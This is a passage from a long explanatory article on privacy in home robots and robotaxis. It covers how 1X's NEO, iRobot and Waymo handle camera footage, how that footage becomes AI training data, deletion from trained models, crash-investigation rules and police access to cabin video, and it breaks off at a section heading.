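It is less clear what data 1X keeps after NEO finishes a chore. According to AiNews, 1X says that NEO works locally by default and that the limited sensor data it sends to fulfil a request "isn't stored". But 1X also says that data from real-world tasks improves NEO's abilities, and that owners can opt out of contributing. Training a model on recordings requires keeping them, so the promise about storage probably covers only routine requests, such as a spoken question that NEO sends to a server. 1X probably keeps data from operator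 sessions unless the owner has opted out. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes 1X's FAQ as saying that the company doesn't sell the data or use it to build a profile of the customer.

Opting out of training doesn't stop an operator from seeing the house. Early buyers must agree to let 1X's staff see inside their homes, according to Ynetnews. An owner could presumably refuse every session, but the robot could then do few chores. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, presents privacy as a sliding scale, with NEO working better the more data an owner gives up.

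The documents a buyer first accepts don't settle these questions. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), anyone who pays the $200 deposit confirms that they have read the company's privacy policy and consent to it. The *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated a day earlier, covers website visits, payments, marketing and job applications, but doesn't mention NEO's cameras, microphones or operators. In it, 1X also says that it does not knowingly collect personal information from children, which would be hard to avoid with a robot that works in family homes. Buyers receive separate terms of sale when 1X invites them to complete the purchase. If they find those terms unacceptable, they can withdraw and get the deposit back for 14 days after the invitation.

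Figure and Tesla had published even less about robots in the home. As of October 2025, according to AiNews, neither had published a specific policy on how its humanoid handles data. The companies' general privacy commitments might apply to a robot in a kitchen, but a household couldn't learn from them who may watch through its cameras.

### Where the controls run

The Ecovacs PIN failed because the check was in the wrong place, and NEO's approvals and no-go zones could fail the same way. If the robot itself refuses connections that the owner hasn't approved, an intruder on 1X's servers can't take control. If only the app or the server enforces the rule, an employee with enough access or an intruder could get around it. 1X doesn't explain on its product page where the rules are enforced. Børnich has called any breach of privacy in such a system "absolutely unforgivable", according to Freethink's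 *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes*, but he told The Jerusalem Post that the risk of one never disappears.

An intruder could do more with NEO than with a vacuum, because NEO can open doors and pick things up. Malwarebytes advises owners to put smart devices on a separate guest network, but this precaution is weaker for NEO because its 5G connection means it may not need the home network. Switching off the Wi-Fi may not take NEO offline either.

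The owner can watch too. 1X advertises that customers can monitor NEO through the app and pilot it "from anywhere in the world" with a virtual-reality headset. A parent could use this to check on a child home from school, but a controlling partner could also use it to follow someone around the house. The approval step wouldn't protect that person, because the partner would be both approving and watching. 1X says NEO's ear lights show information including its battery level and attention, but doesn't say on the product page whether they also change when the owner is looking through its cameras.

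## How does the footage become training data?

Before a model can learn from a Waymo's footage of the woman and her friend on the way to the restaurant, or from NEO's footage of a family at breakfast, someone at the company has to pick out the clip, copy it into a training archive and, in most cases, pay a person to label what it shows. At each step the company could remove information that identifies people, and at several steps more people see the footage.

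### From the back seat to the model

Waymo hasn't published a step-by-step account of how it trains models on cabin footage. But machine-learning teams generally follow the same stages, and Waymo has described parts of its operation to the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises its passenger service.

If a robotaxi company provides a million trips a month and each lasts 15 minutes, one cabin camera per car produces 250,000 hours of video a month. The number of trips is realistic, since Waymo was making more than a million a month in California by September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The trip length is a guess.

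The trip record often identifies people more reliably than the faces in the video. Waymo has the account holder's name and the pickup and drop-off points, so anyone who can match a clip to a trip knows who booked it and may be able to work out where that person lives. The car could remove much of the identifying visual information by blurring faces before it saves the video, but this would make the footage weaker evidence after an assault, for example. A company that wanted both privacy and clear evidence would have to keep a clear copy for a few weeks and a blurred one for training.

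Engineers can't label all 250,000 hours of video, so they choose which parts to label. They can sample trips at random, and even 0.1% of the trips in the illustration is 1,000 trips, or 250 hours of video per camera. By the California State Assembly's figures, Waymo's California trips carried 1.37 million passengers a month, so video from 1,000 trips would show as many as 1,370 passengers, up to 370 of whom hadn't booked the ride.

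Engineers can also use triggers, which pick out clips of notable events. Waymo explains in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the commission, that its software notifies staff when it detects a possible collision, and that Rider Support may call passengers who haven't buckled up. Every contact with Rider Support creates a case record, and Waymo sorts these records by type of problem to find ways to improve the service. Waymo doesn't say that engineers use the records to find training clips, but they would be convenient for that purpose.

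Triggers tend to select people at awkward moments, and sometimes the wrong people. The news report *Waymo is carding some riders. It's a new form of flattery* (2026) describes a TikTok video in which a support agent tells a 31-year-old rider that Waymo has received a notification about a minor in the car. A clip like that is especially useful to engineers because it shows where the software goes wrong.

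California Public Utilities Commission staff approved Waymo's passenger safety plan in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), after Waymo described its in-vehicle detection of unaccompanied minors. If that detector works from images, its developers probably needed pictures of children as well as adults. Waymo doesn't explain where it got any such pictures.

To separate a clip from the rider's account, the company can replace the trip number with a random code. If it then destroys the key that matches codes to trips, an engineer can't look up the rider from the code, but the company also can't find the rider's clips if asked to delete them. If it keeps the key, anyone with access to both the key and the clips can still identify the rider.

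Encryption protects the selected clips on their way to the company's servers, but the company can read whatever arrives, as DJI could with its vacuums' messages. If the car selects the clips, it only has to send those. If the company uploads everything and selects later, its servers also hold the other 99.9% of the footage.

Labelling exposes people the most because a worker has to look at the images. At one frame per second, the 250 hours in the sample contain 900,000 images. If a worker spends 30 seconds on each, the job takes 7,500 hours, which is about four people working full time for a year. Companies therefore often hire outside firms with large workforces. How much a labeller needs to see depends on the task. A company could crop out or blur a passenger's face before a worker marks a phone left on a seat, but judging whether a passenger looks under 18 is much harder with the face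 blurred.

Engineers then assemble the labelled images into a dataset, which several teams may copy and reuse for years. Even with names and trip numbers removed, an image may identify someone by showing a work badge, a distinctive coat or the front of a house through the window. Engineers can strip out the time and location, and they can log where every image came from in case they need to remove it later.

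The risk that a trained model reproduces a person's likeness depends partly on what it outputs. A model that can only return labels such as "bag on the back seat" is unlikely to reveal anyone's face, but a model that generates images or video could produce something close to an image it was trained on.

Finally, engineers test the model on clips they didn't use for training. They may keep these clips longer than any others, because comparing this year's model with last year's requires running both on the same material. Staff also look closely at the clips the model got wrong. A company could avoid keeping customers' faces for testing by using recordings of volunteers instead.

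### Waymo's unreleased opt-out

Riders learned that Waymo was working on a way to opt out of AI training only because a researcher found it before its release. On 5 April 2025, Jane Manchun Wong, who is known for finding unreleased software features, posted a screenshot of a draft Waymo privacy page on X. According to Gizmodo's *Waymo Considering Using In-Vehicle Cameras to Sell Ads and Train Its AI*, the page offered riders a way to stop Waymo "or its affiliates" from using their personal information, including "interior camera data associated with your identity", to train generative AI. A separate passage said that Waymo might share data to tailor advertisements and offers.

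TechCrunch reported the find on Monday 7 April, and Waymo replied the same day. According to Engadget's *Waymo has 'no plans' to sell ads to riders*, Waymo spokesperson Julia Ilina told The Verge that the page contained placeholder text that didn't accurately reflect the feature's purpose. She said Waymo had no plans to use the data for targeted advertising and had not designed its machine-learning systems to identify individuals with it. The feature would not change the privacy policy and would give riders "an opportunity to opt out of data collection for ML training purposes".

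Waymo told Gizmodo that it used the data to train models for safety. It also listed cleanliness, lost items, emergencies, checks on in-car rules and product improvement as uses. It is unclear from the wording whether models do all of these jobs or staff use the footage directly for some of them.

Waymo's claim that the feature wouldn't change its policy is plausible, because its 2024 help page, *Cameras inside the car*, already listed improving products and services among the uses of the cabin cameras. The draft page would have specified that improvement included training and given riders a way to refuse.

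In its denial, Waymo said that it hadn't designed its systems to identify people, but it didn't address the draft's implication that the clips stay linked to riders' accounts. Some link would be hard to avoid, since the setting requires Waymo to know whose clips to leave out. Waymo also answered a question about generative AI by talking about machine learning, a much wider category, so its statement doesn't settle whether it uses cabin footage to train models that generate images.

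Judging by the public evidence, Waymo has not released the opt-out, although TechSpot (2025) ended its report on the episode with relief that customers could apparently opt out of training. Waymo's August 2026 policy, published more than sixteen months after Wong's post, doesn't mention an opt-out from training. Waymo's *Do not sell or share my data* explains a setting in the app's account menu, but that setting only stops Waymo from giving information to third parties for advertising, and only on the device where the rider changes it.

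### The Roomba pictures

iRobot placed development versions of its Roomba J7 robot vacuum in people's homes to collect images that would teach its software to recognise obstacles. In 2020, these machines photographed a young child and a woman on the toilet, and the images later leaked, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022).

In Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online*, the reporter Eileen Guo explained that the images went from the homes to iRobot's servers and then to Scale AI, a San Francisco company that hires contractors to label data. Workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in the images and could see people's faces. Some workers shared at least 15 of the images in social media groups where they discussed their jobs. Someone later passed screenshots to MIT Technology Review, which published its investigation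 in December 2022.

iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the magazine asked for comment. Scale AI said that the workers had broken their agreements, according to Insider's *Roomba Says Sensitive Pics Leaked Online*. Colin Angle, then iRobot's chief executive, stressed that the pictures came from "paid data collectors and employees" who had signed consent agreements, and that none came from customers.

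Nearly a dozen participants then contacted MIT Technology Review, which describes their complaints in *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023). Half a dozen of them supplied copies of a test agreement of about 1,300 words. In it, iRobot said it might use their video and images for machine learning and object detection, but never explicitly said that people would look at the images. iRobot replied that tests involving labelling had additional terms. It had earlier declined to give the magazine its agreements, citing legal reasons.

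These testers came forward after reading about a leak, so they may be unhappier than most. They also disagreed with one another. Igor, who works in IT for a bank, understood that people would tag the videos and thought iRobot had disclosed the collection responsibly. He objected to what happened afterwards, especially the controls that let a contractor export the images. Greg, a software engineer, expected some human review, but less than there was. Several American testers hadn't known that their footage would leave the country.

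Fifteen leaked images reached journalists, a small number next to the more than 2 million that iRobot said it had shared with Scale AI, according to IBM. More may have leaked, because it's hard for a company to know what its contractors have photographed on their screens. iRobot said that it had notified the people who appeared in the 15 images. It didn't answer when MIT Technology Review asked whether it would notify the other participants.

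iRobot could have avoided much of this harm without giving up the project. Software could have set aside frames that contained people before anyone outside the company saw them, since a vacuum learning to avoid cables and chair legs rarely needs a person in the picture. Such software makes mistakes, especially with a camera a few centimetres above the floor, so a small, trusted team would still have had to check the results. Instead, the agreement encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive from the robot's path, including children. That is difficult in a house where children live.

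### Who supplies household footage

Before the leak, more than 95% of iRobot's image data came from the homes of employees or of volunteers recruited through outside companies, according to Insider. Testers told MIT Technology Review that they received gift cards worth $30 to $120 and had to return the robot. One tester got $30 for images his vacuum collected daily over three months.

1X's customers pay for the robots that supply its training data, rather than being paid for the data. Sessions with a remote operator are especially valuable because the operator's movements serve as the labels, so 1X doesn't need to hire someone else to add them. Owners approve these sessions to get chores like laundry done, so it's hard to tell whether they also want to supply training data.

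Other developers film people instead of waiting for robots to reach their homes. In September 2025 Figure, another humanoid maker, announced a partnership with the property company Brookfield, whose holdings include more than 100,000 residential units, to collect video of people in everyday settings. Recording someone who has agreed to wear a camera while washing up is more open than collecting footage through a product they bought for another reason, but the wearer can't consent for everyone else at home.

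### Taking a clip back out

Suppose the woman in the Waymo asks the company to delete the footage of her trip. If Waymo still knows which clips are hers, it can erase the originals. It would also have to find the copies in training datasets, test sets and backups, and any held by a labelling firm. Waymo's *Exercising your privacy rights* says people can ask the company to delete data or stop certain kinds of processing, but warns that Waymo sometimes can't fully meet a request. Its privacy policy doesn't say whether a deletion extends to training data.

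The model is a harder problem, because each correction made during training depends on the parameters that the earlier ones produced. In simplified form, one step is:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × correction

If an engineer had saved the correction from the training step that used the woman's clip, they could reverse it in the finished model's parameters. But every later step started from parameters that her clip had already changed, so the later corrections would have been slightly different without it. To be certain of removing the clip's influence, the engineer would have to retrain the model, at least from that step onwards.

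Engineers can reduce the retraining needed to delete a clip by dividing the data beforehand. They split it into, say, 20 parts, train a separate small model on each and combine the models' answers. Deleting a clip then means retraining only one of the 20 models. However, each model learns from less data, which can make the combined system less accurate. The benefit also shrinks as requests accumulate, because a few hundred deletions spread at random would almost certainly affect all 20 parts.

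Researchers have also tried adjusting a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on particular examples. This is quicker than retraining, but it's hard to prove it worked. A model may give the same answer with or without one clip, so a correct answer doesn't show whether any trace of the clip remains.

Regulators have ordered companies to delete whole models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage app maker it had accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping photos after people deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. Deleting a whole model avoids the technical problem of removing one person's influence from a model that stays in use, but it would be a drastic response to a single rider's request.

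Companies replace their models regularly, so Waymo could make a more practical promise. It could remove a deleted clip from its datasets at once, leave it out of the next training run, and give a date by which it will retire the older model. The woman's clip would then influence the software for a few more months instead of indefinitely. Waymo doesn't promise this, and it tells riders in Europe that withdrawing consent doesn't affect the lawfulness of what it did with their data beforehand.

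### How much real footage is necessary?

Companies have a reasonable case for training on real recordings, because homes and car cabins are full of situations that a designer wouldn't think to stage, such as a black phone on a black seat at night. Angle argued on LinkedIn that collecting such data was how iRobot's robots became smart. MIT Technology Review also wrote in its original investigation that the most realistic data sets are the most useful, in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet*. Passengers also benefit, because they are safer if software notices that someone has collapsed.

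Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at MIT, warned NPR (2026) that carriers might use their duty to protect passengers as a pretext for "indiscriminate accumulation of identifiable data for unspecified future purposes". A company can address this concern by showing which data each model needs. A model that detects collapsed passengers, for instance, may need images of people slumped in their seats, but not their names or destinations.

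iRobot's own data is evidence against the claim that training requires customers' recordings. It developed its obstacle recognition almost entirely with employees and volunteers, and produced the remaining images by building scenes and recording them. Paying volunteers didn't prevent the leak, but it meant that people who had merely bought a vacuum weren't exposed. Volunteers are not a perfect substitute, because early testers are more interested in technology than most people and their homes may differ too.

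Staging training footage should be easier in a robotaxi than in a kitchen. The Waymo filing describes a fleet with two models of car, the Jaguar I-PACE and the newer Ojai, so a company could film actors spilling drinks and leaving bags in the same interiors that riders use. It would still need a range of people, clothing and lighting. Waymo had no customer footage from inside the Ojai before the car carried its first passengers, so any cabin software that worked from the start must have been trained on other data.

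Synthetic (computer-generated) data exposes nobody if no real person's image went into making it. Its labels are accurate because the software that draws a cup on a seat also sets the cup's exact position. The main weakness is that a model can learn quirks of the drawing and then fail on real video. Engineers therefore usually need real recordings to check the result, though far fewer than they would need to train on real footage alone.

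The experimental evidence on blurring is better. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2022), Kaiyu Yang and colleagues blurred the faces in a standard collection of more than a million photographs, about 17% of which showed a face. Models trained on the blurred version were at most about one percentage point less accurate at recognising objects. The loss was larger for things close to a face, such as masks. This suggests that a company could blur passengers' faces and still train a good detector of lost bags, though the photographs weren't of car cabins. Someone who knew the passengers could still recognise them, as with NEO's visitors.

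Processing footage on the device also reduces exposure. Software in the car could check the cabin after each ride and send only an alert such as "cup on rear seat". This works for running a finished model, and NEO and Tesla's robotaxis already do some processing on board, but it doesn't supply new examples for training the next model. Developers can partly solve this problem by training on the device and uploading only the changes to the model's parameters. Those changes can sometimes reveal what the model was trained on, so the company would still have to protect them.

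## What do crash investigators use?

Suppose the Waymo taking the woman and her friend to the restaurant hits a cyclist. An investigator would want to know where the cyclist was, when the car's software detected them and how soon it braked. The car's driving sensors record all of that. Cabin footage would add less. It could show, for example, whether the passengers were wearing seat belts and how the impact threw them about. Waymo lists safety among its reasons for filming passengers. If crash investigators relied on cabin footage, companies would have a strong reason to keep it.

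In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, collects crash reports and looks for defects that warrant a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out the probable cause of the crashes it chooses to investigate and recommends changes. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which driverless cars may go into service.

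### The crash recorder

The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the rules it finalised in April 2026, requires a company to certify that each driverless car has a crash recorder. The recorder must be separate from any other the law requires, and it must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before the car hits another vehicle, a person or an object. The data must stay read-only until someone downloads it to an external device, and the company must preserve it for three years after the collision.

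Crashes are unpredictable, so in practice a recorder has to run continuously and overwrite its oldest data. Thirty seconds covers most of what leads up to a crash in a city. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels about 1,100 feet in that time.

The requirement probably doesn't cover cabin cameras, so a company could comply without filming passengers. It covers sensor data for the functions that the automated driving system controls, and a camera pointed at the back seat doesn't help the car steer or brake.

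After a collision, the California DMV can also require video that the recorder doesn't hold. The video covers the 30 seconds before the collision and includes camera footage marked to show the objects the software was tracking. This lets an investigator tell whether the car failed to detect a cyclist or detected them and responded badly.

When a police officer stops a driverless car for a traffic violation, the DMV may require video and audio from the start of the stop until the officer has finished. The audio could include passengers' voices. The DMV can also ask about other incidents, and the company may have to include photographs and videos in its answer. These provisions don't mention cabin cameras, but their wording is broad enough to cover them. A company that ignores a request or supplies misleading information can lose its permit.

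### Crash reports

Companies must report crashes without waiting for a request. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, applies if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A robotaxi company has five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. Reports of less serious crashes, such as those likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage, are due by the 15th of the following month. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

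The deadline used to be shorter. Under a 2024 decision by the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), operators had to report any collision to the commission and NHTSA at the same time, within one day, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*. In its May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA kept the five-day deadline and said it planned to turn the order into a regulation. The California DMV requires the same report on the federal timetable and will continue to do so even if NHTSA withdraws the order.

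These reports are summaries that help NHTSA decide which crashes to look at more closely. NHTSA makes most of the information public, but a company may ask to keep confidential its narrative of the crash, the part most likely to explain what happened. The order doesn't cover incidents without a collision. In May, NHTSA declined to add near misses because reporting them would be a greater burden on companies.

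### The Cruise video

The best-known regulatory dispute over robotaxi footage followed a crash on 2 October 2023. According to the California State Assembly, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi stopped, then moved off again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Cruise allegedly paused its video before the part that showed the dragging, and the DMV withdrew the company's permit after claims that this misrepresented the crash.

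Cruise never regained permission to operate without a human driver. Its owner, General Motors, decided in late 2024 to stop funding it, and in February 2025 the company said the robotaxi service would not return.

The disputed video of a Cruise robotaxi dragging a pedestrian along the road almost certainly came from outward-facing cameras. Cabin cameras would have been little help. Cruise had the footage but controlled the playback, so an extra camera would not have solved the problem. An investigator who has the complete file can watch it to the end, so the DMV's power to require video is more useful than the company's promise to show it.

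The case also shows a weakness in the crash recorder rule, which requires data only from before a collision. The dragging came after the first impact, so the rule didn't guarantee a record of it. A company may well keep such data anyway, and the DMV can ask for it.

The DMV had few options short of taking Cruise off the road. Two months before the crash, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and one had collided with a fire engine, it could only negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. Under the 2026 rules, it can order a smaller fleet, shorter hours or a smaller service area.

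### Empty cars in Austin and Santa Monica

Some of the best evidence against Waymo has come from cameras owned by others. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its signals on. The Austin school district used cameras on its buses to document 23 incidents in which Waymos illegally passed them, according to Education Week (2026). NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The incidents continued, and the NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026.

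NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, reconstructs an incident on 12 January. A Waymo with nobody inside stopped for a bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and there was no collision.

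Video and the record of this exchange were enough to establish what happened. The NTSB doesn't mention any video or sound from inside the car, which had no passenger. It has not yet explained why the assistant gave the wrong answer, and the images on the assistant's screen would tell investigators more about that than any cabin recording. The school district reported the incident. NHTSA's order did not require Waymo to report it, because there was no collision.

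The second investigation concerns a crash on 23 January, when a Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) says she got out of a car in a queue and hurried into the road between two vehicles. The Waymo, travelling at 17 miles per hour, braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries. A remote assistant, also in Novi, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo told the federal regulator about the crash the same day and filed its formal report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

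The NTSB used video from a school surveillance camera and from the Waymo, and again mentions no cabin footage. The car was empty because it had just dropped off a passenger round the corner. Investigators can use the school's recording to check Waymo's version of events, whereas regulators may have had no such recording in the Cruise case.

Federal investigators also reviewed video in an inquiry into Avride, whose robotaxis customers can order through Uber. The Dallas Observer reports that the footage showed cars merging into neighbouring lanes or vehicles. A driver was monitoring the system in every case, and cabin footage might have shown whether that person was paying attention, but the newspaper describes only how the cars moved.

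These investigations reveal little about what the NTSB would want after a crash with passengers aboard, because both Waymos were empty. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed only four cases as of April 2026: the two Waymo cases, a test car in Arizona with a safety driver, and a low-speed shuttle in Las Vegas. The final Waymo reports may draw on more evidence than the preliminary ones. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman expected the full Austin report to take 12 to 24 months.

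### When a person is driving

Interior cameras are much more useful when someone in the car is responsible for driving it. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. In both, the driver of a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. A camera on the steering column tracks the driver's gaze, and the car warns drivers who look away for too long.

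In the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road ahead for at most 0.4 seconds in the last five seconds before impact. He was mostly looking at the central screen, probably for directions to a charging station. The software still classed him as attentive because every glance at the road reset its timer.

In the Philadelphia crash, the software recorded that the driver had looked ahead for the whole five seconds and classed her as attentive with high confidence. But a still picture from the camera, taken two seconds before impact, showed a dark object in her left hand. The NTSB concluded that she was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by her phone.

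That picture is the best argument in these investigations for saving an image from inside a car, because the gaze data alone would have misled investigators. It doesn't support filming whole trips, since one picture and a few seconds of data were enough. It also doesn't apply easily to robotaxis, whose passengers can look at their phones without endangering anyone.

The NTSB had little information about the road. In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have saved pictures from the forward camera recorded nothing. In the Philadelphia crash, the module saved six pictures, each only 120 by 160 pixels. The driver-facing camera in the same model of car saved a picture with about 64 times as many pixels. Without Ford's help to extract and decrypt the data, investigators couldn't have told whether BlueCruise was on.

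Ford recorded this information voluntarily, because no federal rule requires it. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with such systems to record when the automation was available and in use, which alerts the driver received, and any faults. The recommended items did not include interior video.

### Recording the remote assistant

Airliners carry cockpit voice recorders so that investigators can hear what the crew said before an accident. These recorders would be a poor precedent for a robotaxi company to cite for recording its cabins, because the crew flies the aircraft, while a robotaxi's passengers don't drive it. The remote assistant's words matter most to how the car operates.

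In Austin, the NTSB could already report the question the car sent and the assistant's answer. A fuller record would include the images the assistant saw, any delay in the connection, and how long the assistant took to reply. Investigators could then tell whether the assistant misread a clear picture of the bus or never received one.

This would shift the loss of privacy from passengers to workers, who may find it hard to refuse monitoring by an employer. A company could reduce the harm by using the recordings only for safety investigations, not for routine performance reviews. It would also need far less footage, because it could record only when a car signals for help.

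### Accidents at home

NHTSA's order covers motor vehicles on public roads, and the DMV's rules cover autonomous vehicles. Neither requires makers of home robots to record or report accidents in the home. The South Korean tests of robot vacuums looked for weaknesses in the products and did not reconstruct incidents. Owners, journalists and security researchers revealed the vacuum break-ins, and DJI investigated its own servers.

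That would be a poor way to investigate an injury caused by a humanoid. Suppose the family's NEO spills a pan of hot water on a child. Investigators would need to know whether its software or a remote operator was in control, what commands the robot received and what its cameras recorded. If 1X had the only copy of this information, investigators would have to trust the company to hand over all of it.

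A crash recorder would also be more intrusive in a home. A robotaxi's recorder can leave passengers out because the car steers by sensors that face the road, but NEO finds its way with the same cameras that film the family. 1X could limit the intrusion by having the robot overwrite its recording every 30 seconds unless it falls, drops something or hits someone. The family would also need a button to save the recording, because the robot might not detect that it had hurt anyone. Investigators could learn who was controlling NEO and when, which is one of the main questions, from a log without any pictures.

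### The safety case for cabin footage

Robotaxi companies have safety reasons for filming the cabin that are unrelated to crashes. A cabin camera can show that a passenger has collapsed or attacked another passenger, which outward-facing cameras can't. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) requires operators to report each claim of harassment or assault, with its time and place. The required details don't include video, but footage would often be the best evidence of what happened, and police may want it.

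These are good reasons to record video during the ride and to keep the footage when someone reports a problem, but much weaker reasons to keep footage of other trips. Companies reported 927 crashes involving self-driving cars nationwide in about a year, according to the California State Assembly, while Waymo was providing more than a million trips a month in California alone. Even if all those crashes had happened during Waymo passenger trips in California, they would have affected fewer than one trip in 12,000.

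A company can't delete all its recordings the same evening, because it learns of some problems only later. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks afterwards, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB contacted it. Waymo should learn of a collision much sooner, since its software alerts staff, but a passenger might take weeks to report an assault or a neck injury.

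A company could allow for this by keeping cabin footage for, say, 60 days and then deleting it unless someone had reported an incident. The California DMV requires companies to keep crash data for at least three years but sets no maximum for cabin footage. Companies must either disclose to passengers or anonymise any personal information that isn't needed to operate the car safely. If a company keeps video of an uneventful ride for longer than a late complaint could justify, it is probably keeping it for something other than safety, such as training, and should tell passengers so.

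## When does cabin footage reach police or parents?

Footage that a company records for safety can also become evidence. In the San Mateo case, Waymo called the police while the two teenagers were still in the car.

### The stop in San Mateo

At about 2:10 p.m. on Monday 6 July, a Waymo representative phoned the police in San Mateo, a city south of San Francisco. The caller said that two passengers were intoxicated and shooting out of the car, police spokesperson Jeanine Luna told Phan (2026), in *Waymo calls San Mateo police on teens for drinking, shooting toy guns*. In KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026), Luna adds that the caller described the passengers passing a black firearm back and forth and hiding it from people outside, and reported seeing it recoil.

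The passengers were two 15-year-old boys. Their gun was a toy that fires Orbeez, small gel beads that swell in water, and it appeared to have been painted over. A bystander's photographs showed the boys hanging out of the windows, according to *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo* (Ding, Associated Press, 2026).

Police told Phan that someone at Waymo watched live and gave officers updates. Waymo stopped the car in a shopping centre car park and told the boys it was having trouble. Luna called this a "ruse" that let officers get into position. About half a dozen officers ordered the boys out, with a police dog at the scene. A video the police posted shows some of them with guns drawn, according to 404 Media's *Cops Say Waymo Snitched on Teens for Allegedly Drinking*. The officers found the toy gun and an open container of alcohol, and released the boys to their parents without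 arresting them.

Some reports said Waymo had locked the boys in. One was 97.1 The River's *Waymo car delivers misbehaving teens to California police*, which relied on a local television station. Luna denied this to Ding and said the boys could have got out at any time. Her denial is the best evidence available, but the boys had little reason to leave a car they thought had broken down. The ruse was defensible if Waymo believed the gun was real, since a warning might have led an armed passenger to run or shoot. But it also kept the boys from making an informed choice about whether to stay.

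Police asked for the video from inside the car and said any charges would depend on it. On 9 July, Yahoudai (2026) wrote in *Waymo Locks Two Rowdy Teens in Car Until Police Arrive*, a blog post for an injury law firm, that investigators were already reviewing the video and had sent an underage drinking allegation to juvenile prosecutors. The following week, however, the attorney Mehta wrote in *When Your Self-driving Cab Calls the Cops on You* that police were still waiting for the video. News outlets don't appear to have reported a charging decision since.

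### What Waymo confirmed

Nearly everything known about the stop comes from the police. Waymo sent KTVU its policy statements instead of a comment. It did not answer when Ding asked how it had learned what the boys were doing and whether it had told them the car was pulling over.

The policy statements confirm that staff can watch passengers live. According to Waymo's support page, "Occasionally, in more urgent circumstances, Support may access live video during a trip." Waymo's privacy policy doesn't mention this.

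How Waymo noticed the boys is less clear. Police told Neuman that the company's systems had detected the boys' behaviour, but Luna told Phan that she wasn't sure how Waymo found out. A bystander may have phoned the company. According to Yahoudai, a witness in Santa Monica had called Waymo's customer service on 19 June about several boys hanging out of a car. By August Waymo had added a line to its privacy policy about receiving information from witnesses.

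Whether a bystander or software alerted Waymo matters to every other passenger. If a bystander phoned, staff opened one camera feed in response to a complaint. If software alerted them, Waymo must be analysing the behaviour of many passengers to find the few who cause trouble.

The caller mistook a toy for a firearm. Luna told KTVU that toy guns painted black are dangerous because they look real to "untrained eyes", and Waymo's staff were watching through a camera. The boys suffered the consequences of the mistake, since officers prepared for a shooting. A second staff member might have caught the error by checking the video before the call, but if the gun had been real, someone could have died because of the delay.

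### Warrants and other demands

Police more often have to ask for footage. To get a search warrant, they must persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime, and the warrant must describe what they may take. A subpoena is a written demand for records, and officials can often issue one without a judge's approval. An informal request has no legal force, so a company can refuse it.

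Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has promised to challenge, limit or reject requests that lack a valid legal basis, such as a warrant or court order, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You’re Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant*. She also said the company could resist overly broad demands.

The privacy policy gives riders less protection than Mawakana's promise. In the section on disclosure, Waymo says it may give out personal information to comply with any "legal process, or governmental request", which could include informal requests. Some time between November 2025 and August 2026, the company narrowed a similar line in the section on how it uses information to "enforceable governmental requests". It didn't narrow the disclosure section, although a separate passage for Californians does include the word "enforceable". Adding that word to the main disclosure section would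 bring the policy much closer to the promise.

Neither the promise nor the policy controls what police do with footage once they have it. Los Angeles police obtained a Waymo's video of a hit-and-run and posted it on YouTube, asking for help finding the driver, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car*. The clip carried the label "Waymo Confidential Commercial Information". It showed the street, but police could also publish a clip from inside a car if they thought it would help identify a suspect.

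Cabin footage would be most useful to police when the suspect is a passenger. Ding reports that in June 2026 a burglar stole activewear from a San Francisco yoga studio and left in a Waymo. The cabin video might have shown his face, and the trip record would have shown who booked the ride and where he got out. Ding does not say whether police asked for the video or the trip record.

### How many requests there are

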